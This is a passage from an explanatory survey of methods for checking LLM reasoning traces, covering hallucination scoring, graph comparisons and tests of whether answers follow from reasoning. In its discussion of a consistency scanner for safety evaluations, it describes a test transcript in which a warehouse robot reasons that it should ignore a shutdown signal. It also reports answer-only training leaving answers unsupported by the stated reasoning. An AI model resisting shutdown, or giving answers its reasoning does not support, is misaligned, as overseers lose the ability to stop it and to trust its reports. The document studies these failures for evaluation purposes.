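The last response shows the main weakness of recall, which is that invented facts cost nothing. To catch them, the program could look up each extra triple in the full database and sort it into one of three groups:

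- **Supported:** the database contains the fact or implies it, as with Karbyshev's birth in 1880.
- **Contradicted:** the fact conflicts with the database, as with Karbyshev's service in the Chechen wars.
- **Unknown:** the database neither supports nor contradicts the fact.

A strict tester could reject any trace that contains a contradicted fact and send unknown facts to a person. Treating unknown facts as false would penalise models for gaps in the database. Li and colleagues describe a related method, FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023), which breaks a long text into small factual claims and calculates the percentage that reliable sources support.

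These repairs would still depend on accurate extraction and matching, and they would make some errors more serious. If the program fails to match one relation name, it loses the whole triple, even if both entities are correct.

### Hallucination rates in older models

Li and colleagues used Drowzee to test six models in 2024. The share of responses it classed as hallucinations ranged from 24.7% for GPT-4 to 59.8% for the worst model. The version of GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT had a rate of 42.1%. Small open models had higher rates than GPT-3.5, while the larger Llama2-70B and Mixtral-8x7B had lower ones.

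In 2025, Li and colleagues added GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. GPT-4o's rate was 28.1%, slightly worse than GPT-4's, and the overall range didn't change. On the temporal questions, the nine models' rates ranged from 16.7% to 39.2%.

These results describe models from 2023 and 2024, not current ones. Even for those models, the percentages are hard to interpret because scoring errors can move the rate up or down. True background facts can raise it, while wrong answers, swapped roles and refusals can lower it. Two models with equally accurate reasoning could get different rates if one of them wrote longer explanations.

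Li and colleagues report that, in the sample they used to choose the cut-off, every response with a score below 0.8 was a hallucination. This is some evidence against a large number of false alarms. The result is surprising given the formulas, because models are prompted to list their knowledge, and truthful lists with background facts should often fail. The sample may have contained few such lists, or the program may have used fuller reference graphs or looser matching than the calculations above.

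The temporal and general questions differ in their prompts and reference facts, so the lower rates on temporal questions may not mean that models are better at reasoning about time than at the other tasks. Li and colleagues take the lower rates as a sign of some temporal reasoning ability. Llama2-70B did better than Llama2-7B on the general questions but not on the temporal ones.

Questions with "not" produced the fewest temporal hallucinations, and those with "finally", "globally" and "until" produced the most. Awkward wording may explain part of this pattern. The template for "globally" uses the phrase "globally happen" to mean that an event happened throughout a period, but many readers would take "globally" to mean "worldwide". The language model that tidies the grammar may leave the word in.

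Models generally did worst on natural science and mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too little about these subjects. The scoring method may also lower these results. For example, one stored fact is that the asteroid 4769 Castalia follows 4768 Hartley, which refers to their catalogue numbers. A model that instead listed true facts about the asteroids' orbits would share few relations with the reference graph.

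Li and colleagues also compared the rules that generate the questions. The multi-step composition rules triggered the most hallucinations.

### Knowledge errors and inference errors

In the 2025 paper, inference errors made up about half of the hallucinations on general questions, and knowledge errors made up 42.0% on average. Depending on the model, between 7.9% and 21.1% of these hallucinations involved both kinds of error. Inference errors were also more common than knowledge errors on the temporal questions. Li and colleagues conclude that poor reasoning is the main cause of hallucinations on questions that require logic.

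The evidence for that conclusion is weak, partly because the paper describes two ways of sorting the errors. Algorithm 3 sorts them by their node and edge scores, but in the discussion of limitations, GPT-4 sorts them, and a manual check found it about 71% accurate. If the published split came from the algorithm, "inference error" means a mismatch in relation names. If it came from GPT-4, sorting mistakes could easily explain a gap of about eight percentage points.

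### Later work

The 2025 extension, the clearest later use of the two graph scores, applied the same formulas and 0.8 threshold to questions about time.

Li and colleagues also tried editing facts inside open models to correct the errors Drowzee had found. This helped when they changed fewer than 1,000 facts. With more edits, the models began to produce large amounts of meaningless text.

Several related systems detect hallucinations differently from Drowzee. MetaQA changes the prompt and needs no external database. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, which describes MetaQA, criticises the incomplete coverage, delays and privacy risks of methods that depend on external resources. DrHall, from *Detecting and Reducing the Factual Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2025), relies on the idea that hallucinated answers are unstable, so they are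 more likely to change when the test changes.

*MetaRAG*, by Sok, Luz and Haddam, applies metamorphic testing to systems that retrieve documents before answering. It checks answers against the retrieved evidence, so nobody has to build a general database. However, an answer can agree with a retrieved document and still be false if the document is wrong.

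## What do other structural comparisons preserve?

Turning reasoning into a structure always discards part of the text. Drowzee's two scores keep the names of entities and relations, but not which entities each relation connects. Other methods keep different parts, and each cannot detect errors in the parts it discards.

| Structure | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| List of atomic facts | Single claims, including who did what to whom | How the claims support one another |
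| Path in a knowledge graph | Order and direction of the links between entities | Arguments that join separate branches |
| Entailment tree or formal proof | Which premises support which conclusion | Nothing essential, but few texts fit the format |
| Causal graph | Which event or condition causes which | Reasoning that is not causal, such as calculation |
| Graph of steps without their text | Order of the steps and connections between them | Content of the steps |
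| Sequence of sentence labels | Role of each sentence, such as evidence or claim | Content, and links between distant sentences |

### Atomic facts

An atomic fact is a short statement with one piece of information. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) uses atomic facts to score biographies written by language models. People or a language model split each biography into atomic facts and check each one against a chosen source, in this case Wikipedia. The score is the fraction of the biography's atomic facts that the source supports.

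The unit is smaller than a sentence because many sentences are only partly true. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in 2023 mixed supported and unsupported information. In one example, two biographies score 66.7% and 10%, but a rule that accepts only entirely true texts would give both zero.

The 15 triples from the Karbyshev response can serve as atomic facts. Ten are true, so the response scores 67%. Drowzee's formulas reject the short truthful response with both men's birth years, but it scores 100% here because true background facts no longer count against a response.

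But the score measures only precision, so a trace consisting of one true statement gets 100%, however much it leaves out. Min and colleagues also give every fact the same weight, so the error in Karbyshev's birth year, which ruins the argument, lowers the score no more than a wrong date for the start of World War I would.

Splitting the text into separate facts also removes most of the reasoning. "The frequency falls because the mute adds mass" and "The mute adds mass because the frequency falls" split into the same two facts. An annotator could add the causal claim as a third fact, but a conclusion that depends on five earlier steps is hard to fit into one short statement.

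A fact can also lack support without being false. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported statements from the search-based system PerplexityAI. A single Wikipedia sentence contradicted 13 of them. For another seven, the annotators had to read the whole page, often because the only evidence was that the page left out something it should have mentioned. Three were annotation errors. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps the same formula and the assumption that whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute.

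### Paths through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a large collection of triples. A path is a sequence of triples in which each one starts where the one before it ended. For example, to find Justin Bieber's brother, a program can follow "child of" from Justin to Jeremy Bieber and then "father of" from Jeremy to Jaxon Bieber.

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, compared traces with paths in Freebase, an open database of about 126 million triples. The procedure has four steps:

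1. Prompt the model to write its reasoning in a fixed format, usually with one fact per step.
2. Match each step to a triple in the database. The match score is (*s* + *h* + *t*) / 3, where *s* is the similarity of the Sentence-BERT embeddings, and *h* and *t* measure how well the names of the triple's two entities match the text of the step.
3. Count a factual error if any match score is below 0.7. Otherwise, check that each step starts from the entity where the previous step ended.
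4. Check the final answer.

A trace with true steps in the wrong order fails the third step, but Drowzee would give it full marks. To give partial credit, the program also counts the changes needed to turn the trace's path into the reference path.

The matching rule can accept a step that states the wrong relation. If both names appear in the step, *h* and *t* are both 1, so *s* only has to reach 0.1 for the match score to reach 0.7. The false step "Jeremy Bieber is the brother of Jaxon Bieber" could therefore match the "father of" triple. The program would then build its path from that triple, replacing the model's false relation with the true one. It could correct a reversed relation in the same way, because the path takes its direction from the database.

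Nguyen and colleagues found that models from 2023 often reached the right answer without a valid path. The gap between correct answers and valid paths was wider for larger models, possibly because they knew more answers without having to work them out. Facts missing from Freebase could also have contributed, since a true step with no matching triple counts as an error. In a separate test of telling valid paths from damaged ones, the models could recognise false facts and irrelevant paths but were weaker at noticing steps that were out of order.

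A single path cannot represent every argument. For example, deciding whether Karbyshev or Bernacchi was born first requires both birth years, and neither follows from the other, so the two facts form separate branches that join only at the conclusion.

### Premises and conclusions

An entailment tree can represent such branches. Its leaves are the starting facts, and each higher statement follows from the statements directly below it. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a collection of 1,840 trees that trained students drew for grade-school science questions. The average tree has 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps, according to *METGEN* (2022), which describes a system for generating them.

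The violin question needs a tree with two leaves, "The mute adds mass to the bridge" and "Adding mass lowers the resonance frequency", which together support "The frequency falls". The model that answered "down" because the amplitude decreases used a different premise. Its trace would probably pass a check of atomic facts, because a mute does reduce the amplitude and the frequency does fall. Comparing the premises under each conclusion exposes the error in its reasoning.

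With formal logic, a program can also check whether the premises are sufficient. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a dataset of questions generated from small artificial worlds described in first-order logic, which lets a program translate a model's written steps back into a formal proof. GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT usually made valid individual deductions. They had more trouble when several valid steps were available, because they did not explore the options systematically. So a trace can consist entirely of valid steps and never reach the conclusion.

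A scoring method can also use dependencies to lower the scores of steps that rely on an earlier error. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026) divides solutions to engineering problems into eight stages, such as assumptions, choice of equations and algebra. A language model gives each stage a raw score from 0 to 10. A program then multiplies that score by the average adjusted score of the stages it depends on, divided by 10. In a simple chain where the assumptions score 3 and the choice of equations scores 10, the equations get an adjusted score of 10 × 3/10 = 3. If the algebra that follows scores 10, its adjusted score is also 3. The raw scores show that the mistake was in the assumptions, and the adjusted scores show how much of the solution it affected.

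Trees and proofs need statements that fit together cleanly. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that graph matching may not work for commonsense reasoning, or for mathematics beyond arithmetic word problems, because such reasoning often has no obvious graph.

### One theorem, several proofs

Any comparison with a reference graph has a problem when there is more than one correct argument. Suppose a whole number *n* is divisible by 12, and a model must prove that *n* is even. Two short proofs are:

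- **Route A:** *n* is divisible by 12, so it is divisible by 4, so it is even.
- **Route B:** *n* is divisible by 12, so it is divisible by 6, so it is even.

Each route has two steps. If the reference contains only route A, a program can score a trace by the share of reference steps the trace includes. The next table compares this score with two alternatives. One scores the trace against each route separately and keeps the higher result. The other puts both routes in one graph and calculates the share of the trace's steps that appear in the graph.

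| Trace | Valid proof? | Route A only | Better of A and B | Combined graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 4, so even | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divisible by 6, so even | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Divisible by 4, so odd | No | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Divisible by 4, and also by 6 (then stops) | No | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| *n* = 12*k* = 2 × 6*k*, so even | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With route A as the only reference, the correct proof through 6 scores lower than the false conclusion that *n* is odd.

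*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) reports the same problem on science questions with images, where the same solution could get very different scores depending on the reference it was compared with. It therefore supplies several reference solutions and gives credit for being close to any of them. Nguyen and colleagues also use the closest path when a question has more than one.

*Seeing is Not Reasoning* (2025) describes a combined graph for visual physics questions. One of the paper's measures is the share of the model's edges that match this graph. The unfinished proof in the table would get a perfect score on this measure, so a tester also needs to check that the steps lead to the conclusion.

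People cannot list every route for harder problems. *HOLogicBench* (2026) has 1,379 logic problems with an average of 192 routes each, and an average of nearly 788 in one category. It includes only minimal sufficient derivations, those with no unnecessary steps, because detours would make a full list endless. *LogicGraph* (2026) uses a program to generate problems with 2 to 19 valid routes each, and asks models to find the different routes instead of just one.

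The last proof in the table fails under all three scores because it skips both 4 and 6. A longer list of reference proofs could include it but might still omit some other correct proof. PrOntoQA makes it possible for a program to check whether each step follows from earlier ones, which requires no such list. This works only when the steps can be translated reliably into logic.

### Cause and effect

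*Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalPhys, a benchmark of 3,062 questions about images and videos of physical events, each paired with a causal graph. The graphs' nodes represent objects, their attributes and events, and each edge runs from a cause to its effect. Ten people with backgrounds in science or engineering wrote the questions and graphs.

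The model's explanation stays as text. A second language model, such as GPT-4o, looks for each part of the reference graph in the explanation and gives a yes or no. Apart from the accuracy of the answer, this produces three scores:

- **Entity faithfulness:** the share of the graph's nodes that the explanation mentions.
- **Relation awareness:** the share of the graph's edges that the explanation expresses, in the right direction.
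- **Description correctness:** the share of attributes and events that the explanation describes correctly.

The violin question shows how the scores differ. Suppose the reference graph has two edges, from the mute to the mass of the bridge and from the mass to the frequency. The correct descriptions are that the mass increases and the frequency falls.

| Explanation | Entities | Relations | Descriptions |
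|---|---|---|---|
| The mute adds mass, so the frequency falls | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The mute adds mass because the frequency falls | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The mute reduces the amplitude, so the frequency falls | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |

Only the relation score distinguishes the first explanation from the second, which reverses cause and effect. All three scores measure recall, so an invented cause does not lower them. A correct explanation can still score lower if it takes a different route from the expert's graph.

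Some questions have no reference graph. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 such questions, including what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. GPT-5.4 divides each response into claims, links them with labelled relations and keeps the causal links, which are those that express a cause, condition, result or consequence. It then judges whether the response explicitly supports each one. The process score is the share of causal links that are supported, or zero if there are no causal links.

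Because both the graph and the evidence come from the response, this score measures how clearly the response expresses its causal claims, not whether they are true. A response could claim that fewer smartphones would mean fewer photographs, which would bring the Moon closer to Earth. Both links are explicit, so the response could score 1. Wang and colleagues state that the process score is not a full judgment of real-world causes. They average it with a second score based on a list of requirements for each question, such as keeping to the premise and explaining the main mechanisms.

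Of the six models, GPT-5.5 had the highest process score, at 65.9%, and GLM-5.1 had the lowest, at 54.1%. Human auditors judged 89% to 92% of the links in the extracted graphs valid, so bad extraction probably explains only part of the lost points. The judge's instructions require it to reject any link that the text only implies. A low score may therefore mean that a response leaves sensible links unstated.

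### Predicting correctness from shape

A graph of a trace can also leave out the text entirely. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, tested how much such a graph reveals. Their system, CoT2Graph, converts a trace in four stages:

1. A program splits the trace at words such as "therefore", "however" and "wait", and merges very short pieces.
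2. Llama-3.1-8B reads every pair of steps and labels the link from the earlier to the later one as inference, background, observation, reflection, repetition or none. It also rates the strength of the link from 0 to 10.
3. The program merges steps that repeat one another.
4. It replaces the text of each step with six numbers that describe the step's position and its incoming and outgoing links.

Traces from the smallest DeepSeek model in the study average 62 steps. A trace with *n* steps has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of steps, so Llama has to process nearly 1,900 pairs for a 62-step trace.

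A graph neural network then predicts whether the final answer is correct. It starts with the six numbers for each step and updates them twice, each time combining them with the numbers from the steps that link to that step. It averages the results over the graph and turns the average into a prediction. The table compares its accuracy on GPQA with that of a predictor that uses only the length of the trace and that of an earlier method that represents a trace as a tree.

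| Model that wrote the traces | Length only (%) | Tree (%) | CoT2Graph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9 | 68.2 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6 | 62.9 | 65.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 |

Traces with wrong answers tend to be longer, so length alone helps predict whether an answer is correct. CoT2Graph is 3.4 to 7.8 points more accurate than length alone and 1.8 to 2.5 points more accurate than trees. On the 7B DeepSeek traces, the advantage over trees is 2.3 points, about the same as the standard deviation of CoT2Graph's accuracy over 11 random divisions of the data.

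Correct and incorrect answers were not equally common, so comparing these accuracies with 50% would be misleading. Banfi and colleagues also report macro F1, which gives the two outcomes equal weight. It is only 51.5% for MiMo, which suggests the network classifies one of the outcomes poorly.

The graph also reflects some of the text's content. The network never sees the text, but Llama chose the labels by reading it. When Banfi and colleagues gave every link the same label, accuracy on the 7B DeepSeek traces fell from 70.5% to 66.1%, almost the same as using length alone. Most of the improvement over length therefore depends on the labels.

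The network gave more weight to early planning steps when it correctly predicted that an answer was right. When it correctly predicted that an answer was wrong, it gave more weight to steps in the middle, especially those that combined many earlier lines of reasoning. These patterns show which steps the network relied on, but they don't show that combining many lines of reasoning causes errors.

The predictions can help choose between answers. The 7B DeepSeek model produced five traces for each question in a set from MMLU-Pro. Its average accuracy was 43.2%, and selecting the trace that CoT2Graph rated highest raised this to 54.5%. Combining the rating with a measure of the model's uncertainty raised it to 56.1%. A perfect selector would have reached 68.3%.

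### Why shape cannot check facts

Banfi and colleagues also trained a network on labels from GPT-5 Mini to judge single steps. It identified 66.5% of redundant steps, but only 7.0% of partly hallucinated steps and 7.9% of fully hallucinated ones. A hallucination here is an error within a step, such as a wrong calculation or an unsupported claim. Random guessing among the three labels (correct, partly hallucinated and hallucinated) would find about a third of each kind, so the network probably labelled most steps as correct.

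Redundancy is a relation between steps, so a graph can represent it. The truth of a claim is a relation between the claim and the world. Consider this argument:

- Karbyshev was born in 1880. World War II began in 1939. He was therefore an adult when it began.

Changing 1880 to 1885 makes the first statement false but leaves the inference valid. The steps keep the same order and links, so both versions have the same graph. A predictor that receives only the graph must give both versions the same result, and will be wrong about one of them. More training data cannot fix this, because the graph does not contain the year.

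Shape can still be correlated with factual errors. Hallucinated steps were about 7% more likely than correct ones to appear before a step they depended on. This correlation might help a tester decide which steps to read first, but it cannot show that a particular date is wrong.

One solution is to keep the text in the graph. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to select the earlier steps each step depends on. Another call summarises the parts of the graph, and the program extracts the main path to the answer with its original wording. A language model then compares two traces and picks the better one, based on how sound and efficient they are. This requires no reference graph, and the model can detect a false date if it has learned the correct one. But the method only ranks the two traces against each other,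 and both could contain false claims.

### Labelling the role of each sentence

*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) keeps even less of the structure. It labels each sentence by its role in the argument. Six labels, including claim, evidence and warrant (the reason the evidence supports the claim), come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of arguments. The other two, monitoring and evaluation, come from the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people think about their own thinking. A small language model assigns the labels, and a sentence can have more than one.

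The score has two parts:

- **State validity, *V*:** the program compares each sentence's labels with a list of acceptable combinations, takes the highest Jaccard similarity and averages the results over all sentences.
- **Transition coherence, *C*:** this is ½ × ((good − bad) / total + 1), where the counts refer to moves from one sentence to the next. Evidence followed by a claim is good, while monitoring followed by a hedge is bad.

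The final score is 0.7*V* + 0.3*C*. Suppose a trace has a sentence of evidence, then a claim, then a hedged claim. The first two match acceptable combinations exactly and the third has a similarity of 0.5, so *V* is 2.5/3, or 0.83. If one move is good and the other neutral, *C* is 0.75. The score is about 0.81 and would be the same if the evidence were false. Kim and Yang acknowledge that a fluent argument from a false premise can score well and a correct but hesitant trace can score badly.

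*TRACE* reports a correlation of 0.74 between its scores and benchmark accuracy. This correlation doesn't show whether the scores agree with human judgments of reasoning. Each of the 273 data points is one model's average score and accuracy on one benchmark. Differences in difficulty could account for much of the correlation, because models may both hedge more and make more mistakes on harder benchmarks.

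Differences between models on the same benchmark can look quite unlike the overall trend. On two years of the AIME mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 answered 92% of the problems correctly and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 32%, but their average *TRACE* scores were nearly the same, at 0.581 and 0.582.

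## How can one test whether the answer follows from the reasoning?

Drowzee's published algorithm misses errors like Mistral-7B's on the Canadian election, where the answer contradicted the facts in the trace. A tester can catch them by comparing the trace with the model's own answer. The comparison needs no reference facts or reference answer, so it also works for questions with no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas.

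### Hiding the answer

The basic test has three steps:

1. Hide the model's final answer.
2. Ask a person or another model to read the question and the trace, and to write down the answer that the trace supports, or "none" if it supports no answer.
3. Compare this inferred answer with the hidden one.

For example, suppose a model writes the following about the two men in the Karbyshev question:

- Karbyshev was born in 1960, and Bernacchi died in 1942. A man born in 1960 cannot have fought in the same war as a man who died in 1942.

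A reader who accepts these statements will infer that the answer is no. If the model also answered no, the output is consistent, although both the birth year and the answer are false. The next table compares this trace with a true one, in which both men served in World War I.

| Trace | Inferred answer | Model's answer | Consistent? | Correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False birth year | No | No | Yes | No |
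| False birth year | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| True war service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| True war service | Yes | No | No | No |

The test works only if the reader follows the reasoning even where it is false. *SAIL-RL* (Shu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) makes this an explicit rule for the language model that judges consistency. Under the judge's prompt, reasoning that contains "1+1=3" is consistent with an answer of 3. In another example from the prompt, the reasoning is that the sun is cold, cold things are blue, and the sun is therefore blue, so an answer of "blue" passes. *SAIL-RL* uses separate prompts to check the facts and the logic.

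People usually agree about which answer a trace supports. For *VIDEOP2R* (2025), annotators read the reasoning from 400 responses to multiple-choice questions about videos and extracted the answer from each. They agreed 95% of the time, and most disagreements involved unclear reasoning in which the model seemed to guess. Claude 3.7 did the same task with 96.5% accuracy. A checker that errs 3.5% of the time could report an inconsistency rate of a few percent for a model whose answers always matched its reasoning.

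How often a trace and an answer agree by chance also depends on the number of possible answers. A trace unrelated to the answer would still match it about half the time on evenly balanced yes/no questions, but only about a tenth of the time with ten equally likely options.

### What counts as inconsistent?

Models often try an idea and then reject it, so a trace can contain a wrong answer without being inconsistent. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) therefore counts two conflicting claims as a contradiction only if the model has withdrawn neither. For example, a model contradicts itself if it derives *x* = 3, checks it by substitution and then gives 5 as the answer, but not if it finds a mistake in the derivation and abandons that result before answering.

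A trace may also reach no conclusion. Some studies count this as inconsistent because the trace does not support the answer. Shu and colleagues also fail an answer that introduces numbers or entities missing from the trace. Studies with different rules can therefore report quite different inconsistency rates for the same outputs.

### Readers that correct the mistakes

A capable model may be a poor reader for this test because it tends to correct faulty reasoning. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, a study of pupils' errors in maths. They took 587 word problems with flawed solutions, removed the last one or two lines that gave away each answer, and asked models to continue the work without correcting it. The table shows how often each model reached the flawed solution's answer. The researchers gave the first four models five worked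 examples and trained the last one for this task.

| Model | Same wrong answer (%) | Correct answer (%) | Another answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.7 | 70.7 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.2 | 64.7 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 55.4 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 61.7 | 22.3 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained for the task | 70.2 | 4.6 | 25.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 corrected most of the solutions despite the instruction, while a much smaller model followed the solutions better after training. In a consistency test, such corrections cause two kinds of error. If a flawed trace leads to a wrong answer and the model gives that answer, a reader that corrects the trace will report an inconsistency where there is none. If the model gives the right answer instead, the reader will see a match and miss a real inconsistency.

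The problem is probably smaller for most traces, because they end with a stated conclusion that the reader only has to copy. Ikram and colleagues removed those conclusions, so the models had to finish the calculation themselves.

### Adding a step to reach a given answer

Ikram and colleagues also generated flawed solutions by giving Claude Sonnet 4 a problem, its correct answer and a pupil's wrong answer, and asking for reasoning that reached the wrong answer through one plausible mistake. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, her husband gives her 5 more, and she uses 3 to taste her stew. She then has 12 spoons, and the problem is to find how many were in the package she bought. The correct answer is 10, but the model had to write reasoning that led to 4.

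The model correctly set up *x* − 3 + 5 = 12 and solved it to get *x* = 10. It then wrote that, because Julia had used 3 of her original spoons, the package size was 10 − 6 = 4. The problem contains no 6, and nothing in the solution justifies subtracting it. Ikram and colleagues call this pattern "correct-then-fudge".

The result of a consistency test on this trace depends on how much the tester hides. If the tester hides only a separate answer field, the trace still ends in 4 and matches the answer. If the tester also hides the last sentence, the remaining steps support 10 and the tester finds the mismatch. Alternatively, a reader can check whether each step in the full trace follows from the earlier ones.

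Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 26,584 solutions in this experiment. Another model rated how closely each resembled a typical mistake by a 12- or 13-year-old and gave 23.8% of them the lowest score, mainly for unjustified final steps or broken arithmetic. The trained Llama model continued only 42.9% of the solutions to the required wrong answer. Some unjustified steps passed both of these filters. One such solution correctly finds that a driver must average 90 miles per hour for the rest of a trip, then changes this to 60 because the driver had already been going at 60.

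### Six kinds of inconsistency

Santano developed a more detailed test for transcripts from AI safety evaluations, where many questions have no single right answer. A prompt gives Claude Opus 4.6 the question, the reasoning trace and the answer. If the answer is missing, the test does not apply. Otherwise, Claude checks for the following kinds of inconsistency in order and chooses the first one that fits. If none fits, the transcript counts as consistent.

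| Order | Kind | Description | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Absent reasoning | The text only restates the question or makes general remarks | 0.80 |
| 2 | Contradictory reasoning | The trace argues for incompatible conclusions | 0.00 |
| 3 | Apparent confusion | The trace is incoherent but has no clear contradiction | 0.50 |
| 4 | Reasoning reversal | The trace reaches one conclusion and the answer is another | 0.75 |
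| 5 | Reasoning abandonment | The answer ignores specific points raised in the trace | 0.62 |
| 6 | Perfunctory reasoning | The trace is too thin to have led to such a specific answer | 0.83 |

The order matters because one transcript can fit several descriptions. A trace that argues both for and against an action might also seem to conflict with the answer, and without a fixed order the judge could label it a reversal.

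To measure recall, Santano labelled 60 transcripts from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Santano left the consistent ones unchanged and created the inconsistent ones by editing the trace or the answer. In one of the edited transcripts, a warehouse robot reasons that it should ignore a shutdown signal and keep sorting packages. Santano replaced its answer with one that accepts the shutdown, which made the transcript a reasoning reversal.

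Overall, the scanner had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.71. It correctly labeled none of the five transcripts with contradictory reasoning, but it probably marked most of them as inconsistent in some other way. Its precision for the "consistent" label was 0.94, which implies that it wrongly gave that label to only about one transcript. The scanner may therefore be better at detecting inconsistency than at classifying it.

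These figures are uncertain because there were only four to seven clear examples of each kind. Santano also chose Claude Opus 4.6 for its performance on the same 60 transcripts, so its scores on new transcripts may be somewhat lower. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.63 with the same prompt.

*AbductionBench* (2026) includes a prompt for finding contradictions within a trace. A judge reads the numbered steps and marks a 1 beside each step that a later step contradicts, unless the model acknowledges or resolves the conflict. A step that the model later corrects gets a 0. This could help catch the kind of error that Santano's scanner missed, because the judge has to consider each step separately.

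### Inconsistency in safety evaluations

Santano then ran the scanner on new transcripts from three models. The inconsistency rate ranged from 0% to 26%, depending on the model and the test. The test with a rate of 0% for all three models had only one transcript per model, too few to show much about how often they are inconsistent. The other tests had 100 questions each.

On open-ended moral questions, the rate was about 1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 10% for gpt-oss-120b. On multiple-choice questions that asked which stage of a model's development a text came from, the rate was 26% for Gemini, 15% for DeepSeek and 7% for gpt-oss. With 100 questions, a rate of 26% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 35%, even if every verdict is right.

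Most of the flagged transcripts had thin or missing reasoning rather than a contradiction. This makes the Gemini result hard to interpret. Perfunctory reasoning was Gemini's most common problem on that test, but the summaries Santano received may have left out support that was in the full traces. Many of the flagged DeepSeek transcripts had no real reasoning. In one, the reasoning field was empty and the model answered "No", so the trace neither supported nor contradicted the answer.

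Some answers also clearly reversed the reasoning. Gemini had to identify the likely source of a file of software build instructions. Its reasoning summary first favoured pretraining data and then an evaluation, but its answer was pretraining data.

Other verdicts are debatable. A user asked gpt-oss-120b whether to speed up drilling that would probably kill organisms near the site. The model's trace included the option of offering general ethical remarks but ended with a decision to give "a brief refusal", and the model then gave one. The scanner labelled this as reasoning abandonment with high confidence because the answer omitted the ethical remarks, but a reader could just as reasonably call the answer consistent with the trace.

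### Training on correct answers

Training that rewards only the answer can make a model's reasoning inconsistent with its answer. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CORA*, using four Qwen models with 2 to 7 billion parameters that answer questions about images. The models' training rewarded correct answers and the required format.

Cao and colleagues collected about 719,000 responses from the early, middle and late stages of training. They used GPT-5 to extract the reasoning trace's conclusion and the final answer from each response, and to judge whether the two meant the same thing. A response counts as inconsistent if the conclusion and answer differ in meaning or if the trace has no clear conclusion. The inconsistency rate is the number of inconsistent responses divided by the number of valid ones.

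The rate of inconsistency between reasoning and answer was higher for mathematics and visual puzzles than for simpler questions about what was in an image. It did not fall as training went on, and often rose. In the inconsistent responses, the final answer was right more often than the conclusion reached in the reasoning. In one example, the model had to say whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera. It reasoned that the trailer was closer, then correctly answered that the cone was.

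Random errors in copying the conclusion would not explain this pattern, because such an error always makes a right conclusion wrong but only sometimes makes a wrong one right. Cao and colleagues suggest that the models learned shortcuts to the answer. The reward is the same whether or not the trace supports the answer, so training does little to make the answer follow from the trace.

When a model's answer and reasoning disagree, the reasoning is sometimes the correct part. *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (2026) describes a test on Italian proverbs in which DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 sometimes gave answers that contradicted their reasoning traces. In every such case, the conclusion in the trace was correct. A consistency test can detect this kind of contradiction, but someone still has to check which part is correct.

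In *AutoRubric*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much inconsistency between reasoning and answer affects benchmark scores. Their strict accuracy is the share of responses in which the answer is correct and matches the conclusion of the reasoning trace. One response fails because the model measures a line as about 5 cm long but then answers 4, which is correct. The table gives averages over five benchmarks for models with 7 billion parameters.

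| Model | Accuracy (%) | Strict accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before further training | 49.04 | 45.24 | 3.80 |
| The same model after answer-only training | 53.75 | 47.06 | 6.69 |
| The same model after AutoRubric training | 55.26 | 53.24 | 2.02 |
| VL-Rethinker | 54.15 | 49.22 | 4.93 |
| NoisyRollout | 52.39 | 50.66 | 1.73 |

Answer-only training raised ordinary accuracy by 4.71 points but strict accuracy by only 1.82, so about 60% of the apparent improvement came from correct answers that the model's reasoning did not support. Rankings also depend on the measure, since VL-Rethinker has higher accuracy than NoisyRollout but lower strict accuracy.

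AutoRubric rewards a model for good reasoning as well as for correct answers. A language model compares several of the trained model's successful solutions to the same problem and lists the steps they share. During training, another model checks how many of those steps appear in each new solution. On one mathematics benchmark, the inconsistency rate stayed above 20% and rose when training rewarded only the answer, but remained around 10% with AutoRubric.

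Jia and colleagues checked their consistency judge by hand on 100 responses, 20 from each benchmark. The judge found more than 85% of the inconsistencies, and more than 90% of those it reported were real. This is good evidence that the judge is useful, but the 85% figure is imprecise. If a fifth of the responses were inconsistent, that figure would be based on only 20 cases.

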